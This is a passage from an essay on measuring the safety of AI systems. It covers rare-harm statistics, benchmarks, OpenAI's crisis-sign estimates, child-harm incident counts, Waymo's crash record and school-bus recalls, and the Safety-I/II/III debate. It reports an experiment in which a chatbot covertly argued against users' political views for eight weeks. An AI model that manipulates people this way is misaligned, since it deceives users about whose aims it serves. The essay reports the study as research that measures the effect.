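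A second method forecasts when a conversation will go wrong. Pan and colleagues cite 2026 research by Li, Krishnan and Padman, who studied conversations in which somebody keeps pressing a model to contradict itself. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Abrupt shifts in meaning sharply raised the chance of an inconsistent answer, and some of the statistical models could predict the first one before it appeared. A similar method might help with the long conversations in which OpenAI's guardrails weakened, although an inconsistent answer is much easier to detect than a growing dependence.

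Developers can also extrapolate from near misses. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model will give a particular bad answer, even if that probability is so low that the answer never appears. They then look at how the highest probability grows as they add prompts. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts, and one in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts. If the trend continues, the worst of 10 million prompts will produce the bad answer one time in 10. Engineers use the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to plan for floods higher than any on record.

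I'd be cautious about that last step in particular.

The trend has to hold for a thousand times as many prompts as anyone tested, and the test prompts have to resemble what users will type. Developers also have to specify the bad answer in advance, so they can't use the method to find a kind of harm they haven't thought of.

### Why small increases are hard to detect

The rule of three applies when testers have observed no failures. Most diffuse harms have a background rate, because people quarrel, become lonely and attempt suicide whether or not they use a chatbot. A company therefore has to compare groups of users to tell whether its chatbot changes that rate.

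Imagine that 0.10% of users reach a crisis in a given month with the old version of a chatbot, and 0.11% with the new one. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*. Among that many people, the increase would mean 80,000 more crises. To detect it, the company could assign users to the two versions at random. The number of people it needs in each group is roughly

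*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the company an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. With rates of 0.0010 and 0.0011, *n* is about 1.6 million.

The sample size formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so detecting small differences requires very large samples. If the new version doubled the rate to 0.20%, about 23,500 people per group would be enough.

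OpenAI could easily put 1.6 million people in each group, though a hospital or a small company could not. But OpenAI would also have to find out who had reached a crisis. Suppose it uses a detector that catches 90% of crises and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The detector would flag about 1.1% of users in each group, and more than nine in ten of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI would then need about 21 million people per group.

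Comparing two versions also can't reveal harm that both cause. To detect such harm, the company would need to compare users with a group of people who don't use the chatbot at all.

### Cancers found between screenings

The same arithmetic applies to medical research. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of breast screening. In one group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them spot cancers. In the other, two radiologists read every scan without AI. The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last screening.

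The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or 12% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not settle whether AI reduces them. By the formula above, detecting a true difference of this size would take about 590,000 women per group, or 11 times as many as took part.

The researchers designed the trial to answer an easier question, which was whether AI-supported screening increased missed cancers by at most 20%. The result met that standard, because the top of the interval was an 18% increase. AI companies could copy this design by deciding before an update how much deterioration they would accept, then testing whether they can rule out anything larger. The choice of margin matters, though, because an 18% increase in missed cancers would be serious, and this trial could not rule it out.

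Gommers and colleagues got a clearer answer from a measure with more events. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Finding more cancers at screening is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether patients live longer or suffer less, which is what they care about.

The trial began enrolling women in April 2021 and its results on interval cancers appeared almost five years later, in January 2026, whereas few chatbots stay unchanged for six months.

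### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A chatbot that quietly pushes its users towards a political view would do diffuse harm. No single reply might look objectionable, and users wouldn't know they had been harmed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured this effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

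Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

A simple comparison needs about 120 people per group to detect the larger effect and about 13,600 to detect the smaller one. Researchers need fewer people if they know what participants thought beforehand, but an effect this small is still near the limit of what an experiment with a few thousand people can detect.

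A shift of one percentage point among a million users would change 10,000 answers, if the effect held up and always went in the same direction. In this experiment the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so across a population many of the changes would cancel out. Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because no one has to sit through an openly persuasive conversation with a real chatbot.

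The study covered one policy and eight weeks, so it can't rule out larger effects from years of use. It is still better evidence than any number of transcripts, because it had a control group and measured what people believed rather than what the chatbot wrote. An operator could study sycophancy the same way.

### What safety benchmarks leave out

Before launch, developers get most of their evidence from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 81% test only risks the designers had defined in advance, such as toxic language or a fixed list of tricks for getting round a model's rules. Another 33 look for new examples of familiar risks, and only two look for risks nobody had anticipated.

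In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate. Such a rate can count swearing at a user and explaining how to make a nerve agent as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. The acceptable-risk account requires both probability and severity, but most benchmarks don't measure severity.

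Most of the benchmarks are also poor evidence for Safety-II. Yu and colleagues found that 89% use fixed data and 68% consist of single exchanges with a model, which can't reveal a harm that builds up over a long conversation. One researcher classified the benchmarks and a second checked the classifications. Yu and colleagues advise treating the exact counts as rough, but both percentages are high enough that small errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

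A fixed test is useful for comparing two models or noticing that an old fault has come back. But a company misuses the test if it presents a 98% pass rate as the probability that its product is safe.

### From refusal rates to exposure

Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction. A benchmark measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, but some kinds of request are far more common than others. To estimate how often harmful answers occur in use, they multiply the share of requests that the model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are:

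exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The paper illustrates the formula with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, and with prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of its four published results don't match what the formula gives. The table gives the published and recomputed figures as harmful answers per million queries.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Published | Recomputed |
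|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,010 |

Swapping the prevalences for sexual content and for violence and extremism in the formula produces the two wrong figures. The corrected figures make sexual content about six times as frequent as violence and extremism, while the published table makes it about a tenth as frequent. The paper's appendix also ranks sexual content higher, although its main text repeats the wrong figure for violence and extremism.

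The mistake doesn't affect the main point. The model refuses more than 80% of requests in every category, yet estimated exposure is about 800 times higher for sexual content than for self-harm. The formula measures only exposure, so severity has to be assessed separately. One answer that helps somebody kill themselves may matter more than thousands of explicit stories.

It also assumes that real requests are as hard to handle as the test prompts and that every refusal is safe. The second assumption is clearly wrong for self-harm, because a chatbot that refused to talk to suicidal users would score perfectly while turning away people who had nowhere else to get help.

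Yu and colleagues avoid some of these problems in a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. They scored how well chatbots responded and combined the scores with estimates of how many teenagers use each product and how common and serious each mental health problem is. In scenarios involving suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But they put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%, and estimated the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5.

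These are rough estimates of potential harm, not counts of injured teenagers. They depend on an assumed number of monthly conversations and on a model's judgements, which exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled responses. Even so, they are much closer to what a regulator needs than two identical failure rates are.

### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

Only the company that runs a chatbot can measure prevalence directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly users who show each of three kinds of warning sign. The last column applies these estimates to 800 million users.

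| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows overlap. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially, because small differences in how it measures rare events can greatly affect the results. It also has to tolerate some false positives for its detector to catch enough of the real cases.

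Many of the people counted in the table would have been in crisis anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them, so the table doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. The number of people affected over a year also can't be calculated from these estimates. If the same people show suicidal signs every week, the yearly total is 1.2 million, but if they are different people each week, it is more than 60 million. The true number must be somewhere between the two, and OpenAI could narrow the range by following users over time.

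OpenAI also tested its updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and an automated grader found that 91% of the responses met the company's standards. The remaining 9% doesn't show how many of the 1.2 million people get a bad response each week, because OpenAI chose conversations where models were likely to fail, and it says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The standard is also somewhat uncertain, because the clinicians who judged responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

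OpenAI estimates that, in real use, the ChatGPT update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% for suicide and self-harm and by about 80% for emotional reliance. If the detector recognises the old and new models' failures equally well, this is decent evidence that a control improved. But OpenAI doesn't say how many bad responses remain, and the estimates don't show whether fewer people died. Finding that out would require linking ChatGPT use to health records, which would raise serious privacy problems.

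### Incident counts without exposure

Outsiders who lack the company's data often count public reports instead. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed children or plausibly could have. They classed each incident by its main failure: 779 were failures in how people deployed, governed or used the system, 297 were misuse, 196 were failures of the model and 59 were failures of privacy or data handling.

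A weapons detector at an American high school mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The model's mistake was ordinary, but it became dangerous because nobody had to confirm the detection before the police responded.

The study supports the view that testing only the models misses many of the ways AI harms children, but it doesn't show that models cause only 15% of the harm. Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional, because the people who classified the incidents agreed only moderately on what had failed. The study also assigns each incident one main failure, so its counts can't show how many incidents had causes spread across several failures.

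Slow harms are even less visible. The researchers defined an incident as a discrete event or episode that had become public, and warn that reports over-represent acute and newsworthy harms compared with those that build up in private. They recorded 316 cases of sexualised depictions of children and 79 of addiction or compulsive use. These counts don't show that the first problem is four times as common, because a fake nude image that circulates around a school is far more likely to make the news than a child who can't stop talking to a chatbot.

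In simplified form, the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × rate of harm × share of harms reported

If incident reports double in a year, the product may have become twice as dangerous, gained twice as many users, or started to attract journalists' attention. A product that has become safer can still produce more reports if its use grows fast enough.

Accounting for exposure, such as miles driven, can reverse a comparison between systems. Pan and colleagues analysed disengagements, in which a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode, from tests on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had more disengagements than Zoox, 224 against 58, but it drove far more miles, and its rate per 1,000 miles was lower, at 0.083 against 0.593. These rates don't settle which car was safer, because a disengagement isn't a crash and a cautious operator may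 take over more often.

Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month. But its disengagements were more unevenly spread over time than independent events would be, and once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

A single incident can prove that a constraint failed or reveal a hazard that nobody had listed, even if investigators don't know the exposure. They need exposure to say how often such incidents happen, whether they are becoming more common, or which of two products is riskier. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues suggest recording hours of work or the number of times they use a tool, which would serve the same purpose as miles. Chatbot companies already know how many conversations they host, but unless they publish those figures by age group and type of use, nobody else can turn a count of injured users into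 a rate.

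## Where the accounts reach different verdicts on the same system

Even people who have all of a company's figures can disagree about whether its product is safe, because each definition makes different facts decisive. Here are four cases, of which the first three are invented:

- A companion chatbot meets every requirement in its specification. It never claims to be human, and it gives a crisis line whenever it should. Some users gradually stop seeing their friends, which no requirement covers.
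- A hospital uses a language model to draft prescriptions. The model gets the dose wrong in 5% of them, and a pharmacist has caught every mistake so far.
- An AI agent that books travel improves from a 99% success rate to 99.9%, while its use grows from 1 million bookings a year to 100 million. Failed bookings rise from 10,000 to 100,000.
- A fleet of robotaxis injures far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Its cars sometimes drive past stopped school buses, and its engineers know how to fix this.

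The table applies each definition literally.

| Case | Safety-I | Safety-II | Safety-III | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Safe, since nothing has failed | Unsafe, if losing friends counts as going wrong | Unsafe, if stakeholders listed that loss | Depends on how many users lose how much |
| Prescriptions | Unsafe, since one dose in 20 is wrong | Safe, since the work succeeds | Safe only if the hospital makes sure the check happens | Safe so far |
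| Travel agent | Worse by count, better by rate | Better | Depends on the losses and controls, not the count | Better per booking, worse in total |
| Robotaxis | Unsafe until fixed | Safe, since almost every trip goes well | Unsafe, since nobody has controlled a known hazard | Safe if the limit is the human rate |

Reading a definition more broadly can change some of these verdicts. For instance, a defender of Safety-I could call the chatbot's specification a fault, but only after somebody noticed the lost friendships.

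The hospital's verdict depends on how much evidence there is about how often the pharmacist misses a wrong dose. If she has caught 10,000 wrong doses in a row, the rule of three puts her miss rate below about 3 in 10,000. Since 5% of drafts are wrong, at most about 15 prescriptions per million would then reach a patient with the wrong dose. That may well be acceptable, but the figure holds only while she has as much time as she had when she made those catches. An analyst using Safety-III would want to know who guarantees her that time.

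Something like the travel agent's growth has already happened with driverless cars. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that the American rate of incidents involving injury or property damage fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Miles driven grew by a factor of about 3.3, so the number of incidents nearly doubled. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year while the crash rate per mile fell.

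Whether the extra failures make things worse depends on what the new use replaces. Suppose travellers used to make the additional 99 million bookings themselves and got 2% of them wrong. They made 1.98 million mistakes a year, compared with the agent's 99,000. But if nobody would have made those bookings without the agent, all 99,000 failures are new. Robotaxis mostly replace trips that people would have made in other cars, which is why so much of the argument about them is about how they compare with human drivers.

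### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's own peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers its first 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. It compares crashes over those miles with police-reported crashes of similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a suspected serious injury or death. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the reduction in injury crashes was 79%.

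Collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Those causing injury fell by 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and those setting off an airbag by 91% (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, calculated by the same methods. The table gives crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

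| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The 95% reduction is based on about three serious crashes involving Waymo's cars, where human drivers would have had about 58. That gap is too wide to be due to chance, even though three is a small count. Assuming the crashes are independent and the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which is a reduction of 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison.

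An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found a similar result. Over nearly 50 million miles driven before 2025, there were 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind people normally report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The results varied between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

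Auto Service World notes that nearly half of the Waymo cars in those crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. This probably explains only a little of the difference, because Waymo's injury figures include people in other vehicles and on foot, and its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

The choice of baseline is more contentious. Waymo compares its cars with all the human drivers in an area, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) called this bar "way too low" in a headline. Waymo replies that the comparison shows how its cars affect current road safety. To calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, it would also need to know how many miles they drive, and nobody records that.

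Insurers know how old a vehicle is, so Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re could compare Waymo's cars with newer human-driven ones. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models, so better equipment explains very little of the gap. The study doesn't separate careful drivers from careless ones.

### The school buses

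American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the sign was still out.

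The recall notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, gives the sequence (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo saw the first such event on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and it corrected every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its safety board considered, among other things, how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles anyway. Police had issued 12 citations, and no car had hit anyone.

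So far, the story is a good example of finding and fixing a fault. The feature and the predictions each had a sensible purpose. Their interaction caused the problem, but one software update could remove it.

Yet Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Austin's school district had documented 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall. One had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) attributes this account to federal investigators' preliminary findings, which also record that six vehicles in all passed the bus during that stop.

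In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* includes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Another recall followed in May 2026 because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). A June recall addressed the risk that cars would drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

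On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone near San Francisco. Six days later California barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard" to public safety. But Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. After the ban, Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the United States. It also issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

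### Why a safer fleet can still have a defect

A fleet of self-driving cars can need a recall and still be much safer than the traffic around it, because regulators and statisticians assess different things. American law requires a manufacturer to remedy a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the cars have a good overall record. A regulator looking for defects therefore examines one behaviour and asks whether it is dangerous and whether the manufacturer can correct it. A statistician studying the fleet adds up all the crashes and asks what would happen if these cars replaced human drivers.

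NHTSA doesn't have to wait for an injury before it investigates. It opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025 based on a single media report, with no crashes on file. In its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had very likely happened already. It makes sense to consider mileage, because one report about a rarely used car would have been much weaker evidence of other incidents.

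Fleet statistics would have been almost useless for finding this defect, because passing a bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash rate. Even if one of the cars had killed a child, Waymo's count of serious crashes would have risen only from three to four, and the reduction in serious crashes would have fallen from 95% to 93%. A company that judged its software only by that percentage would see no reason to change it.

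A defect investigation also doesn't help decide whether the cars should be on the road at all, because investigators have no reason to count the crashes that didn't happen. If Waymo had parked every car for the eight weeks from the first known event until it finished installing the correction, its cars would have driven 16 million fewer miles, at two million miles a week. If average human drivers had covered those miles instead, there would have been about 50 more injury crashes, based on the figures in the table above.

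However, most of the hazard could be removed without parking the whole fleet. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads only in the mornings and afternoons of school days, when children were using the buses. This restriction would give up only a small part of the fleet's benefit.

### Whether beating the average driver is enough

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that an automated car is not safe enough just because it crashes less often than the average human driver. One reason he and the law professor William Widen give is fairness. A fleet could halve total deaths while killing more pedestrians than before, and the people who bore the extra risk might never have ridden in one of the cars.

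Another reason is how we judge human drivers. A driver who runs a stop sign and hits a child can't defend himself by pointing to 20 years without an accident. Koopman and Widen think a company whose software drives negligently should owe its victims the same duty of care. Koopman also warns against announcing that robotaxis save lives before they have driven enough miles to compare their death rate with that of human drivers.

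Waymo's figures partly address the worry about fairness. Its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists, so these groups have benefited along with everyone else. But children getting off school buses are too small a group for the figures to show whether they have benefited too. The argument about negligence doesn't depend on the figures.

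People who stress lives saved reply that delay also causes deaths. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled two policies: introducing automated cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers, or waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, introducing them early prevented more harm. In eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, the physician Jonathan Slotkin argues that the enormous toll of ordinary crashes is a reason for policymakers to plan for more autonomous vehicles, with independent checks on the companies' data.

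This is a strong argument for allowing the cars on city streets. It doesn't justify leaving a known defect in place, since the lives saved at intersections don't depend on driving past school buses. The two sides conflict only when a defect takes a long time to fix and the company can't avoid the situations that trigger it.

Freeways may be such a case, but little data supports the argument from lives saved there. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have driven too few freeway miles. No crash statistics exist that could show whether California's ban is increasing or reducing deaths.

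Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more demanding comparison. It requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Act also requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel legally, meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. A fleet that often broke traffic rules could fail that requirement even if it never hurt anyone.

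The British standard addresses the complaint that the average driver is too low a bar, but compliance is much harder to measure. Companies have to simulate a careful driver because they have no crash rate for one. After a Waymo car hit a girl outside a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, leaving her with minor injuries, the company said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph.

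That comparison starts at the moment the girl stepped into the road. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly, because children and a crossing guard were nearby and cars were double-parked at the kerb. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave around schools at those times, which includes the car's 17 mph speed as well as its braking. A model of attentive driving can easily leave out part of careful driving, such as slowing down before a child steps out.

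### Why robotaxi harm is easier to count

This whole debate relies on numbers that most AI products don't have. A robotaxi does one job, and three features of that job mean the harm it causes can be counted.

| What counting requires | Robotaxi | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | A collision, with a time and a place | Often private and gradual |
| Recorded exposure | Miles, which Waymo publishes | Conversations, which companies log but seldom publish by type of user |
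| Human baseline | Police records and mileage for human drivers | None for most uses |

Crashes are visible because they damage objects and people on public roads. Companies that run automated cars in the United States must report even minor contact that allegedly causes damage. When a chatbot makes a lonely user lonelier, the harm can't be traced to a single event like a crash. The user may never connect the change with the chatbot, and no law requires anyone to report it.

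Nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing the miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types among automated and human-driven cars, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that reports crashes. However, this comparison can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people do. Waymo publishes its miles voluntarily. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* had to estimate the industry's total miles for 2025 by extrapolating from Waymo's figures and two estimates of Waymo's market share, 49% and 68%.

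The human baseline is probably the hardest to replace. A chatbot user might otherwise have turned to a friend, a therapist, a search engine or nobody, and there are no records of how often a friend's advice ends badly. A general-purpose chatbot would also need a different baseline for each use. A narrower product can have a baseline. For example, the Swedish breast screening trial compared AI-supported screening with screening by two radiologists.

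Even the robotaxi figures took a great deal of work. The IIHS researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records and ended up with 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that people would normally have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) argues that the federal system for monitoring these vehicles isn't good enough to keep track of them as they spread. Regulators also estimate that human drivers don't report 32% of crashes with injuries, so Waymo has to adjust the human crash rate upwards.

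Chatbot companies have the advantage of holding a transcript of nearly everything their product does. A company that looks can fairly easily find replies that broke a constraint without hurting anyone, the chatbot equivalent of passing a school bus. Outsiders can't search those transcripts, whereas the violations in Austin came to light partly because the school district had put cameras on its own buses.

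### Whether the accounts are rivals

Hollnagel and colleagues write that the way forward lies in "combining the two ways of thinking", Safety-I and Safety-II, rather than choosing between them. Organisations can keep many of their existing methods and add new ones. They also classify the definition of safety as an acceptable level of risk under Safety-I, because it judges safety by how little goes wrong.

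Leveson rejects Hollnagel's division of the field into Safety-I and Safety-II. She adds columns for standard safety engineering and Safety-III to his table comparing the two, and describes Safety-II as the opposite of the systems approach. In her view, combining Safety-I with Safety-II would mean joining a description of something hardly anyone does to a theory that is wrong.

Her main argument is that more can go right without less going wrong, as when a chemical plant meets its quota while polluting its surroundings. Similarly, patients may enjoy their hospital meals without being any safer.

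Each of the numbered accounts contains both a definition of safety and a method for achieving it, and the dispute over definitions differs from the dispute over methods. A definition is the condition a system has to meet to count as safe. A method is something people do to bring that condition about, such as reading incident reports or drawing a control structure.

Take the definitions first. Let *R* be the number of outcomes that go right, *W* the number that go wrong and *N* the total, so that

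*R* + *W* = *N*

If everyone judges outcomes by one standard and *N* stays the same, every increase in *R* reduces *W* by the same amount. "As many things as possible go right" and "as few things as possible go wrong" are then the same goal, so there is nothing to combine. The equation doesn't hold for Leveson's hospital meals, where one standard defines going right and another defines going wrong. The travel agent example keeps one standard but increases *N*, so *R* rises by nearly 99 million while *W* rises by 90,000. In that case *W* is the number that matters for safety, which is a good reason not to adopt Safety-II as a definition.

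The methods are much easier to combine, and one company could use all four on the school bus violations. Waymo's engineers traced the fault to a software release and corrected it, which is the Safety-I approach. A reviewer following Safety-II would also study the stops where the cars waited properly, and might notice how much depended on quick answers from remote assistants. An STPA analyst would start with the constraint that a car must not move until the bus has retracted its stop arm, then list everything that could override it. That list should include the feature for priority vehicles and the assistant in Michigan. A statistician would count violations per thousand encounters with buses to check whether the corrections were working.

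The accounts would sometimes disagree about what to do. The feature for priority vehicles was a kind of adaptation, since it let a car depart from its normal behaviour to help a bus get through. Waymo kept the feature but changed the software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying still for a school bus. Leveson recommends this approach when she says that people and machines should be free to adapt inside safe boundaries. Hollnagel and colleagues could accept it too, since they want organisations to manage variation as well as encourage it.

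Leveson's table narrows the gap further. In the Safety-III column, she writes that people usually vary their performance "for very good reasons", and she wants organisations to learn from audits of how a system is performing as well as from accidents. Much of the dispute about methods is therefore about emphasis and whether Hollnagel has described other engineers fairly.

One disagreement about definitions remains, between the two loss-bounding accounts. Fewer crashes at intersections can make up for a danger to children at bus stops if safety means keeping total risk below the human level, but not if it means controlling every hazard that leads to an unacceptable loss. Aven's proposal to bring risk science into all of the numbered accounts would help people estimate how large each risk is, but not decide whether a benefit to one group can make up for a danger to another.

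Regulators can narrow this gap without choosing between the two definitions. Britain's rule that operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable would oblige a company to correct the school-bus fault even if its fleet were already far below the limit, because the correction costs so little. American defect law leads to the same result. The two definitions would still lead to opposite decisions about a defect that nobody could correct or avoid without taking the cars off the road. Waymo's school-bus fault was not such a defect, because a software update took less than two weeks to install and the schools in Austin had asked the company to keep its cars off the road for only a few hours a day.
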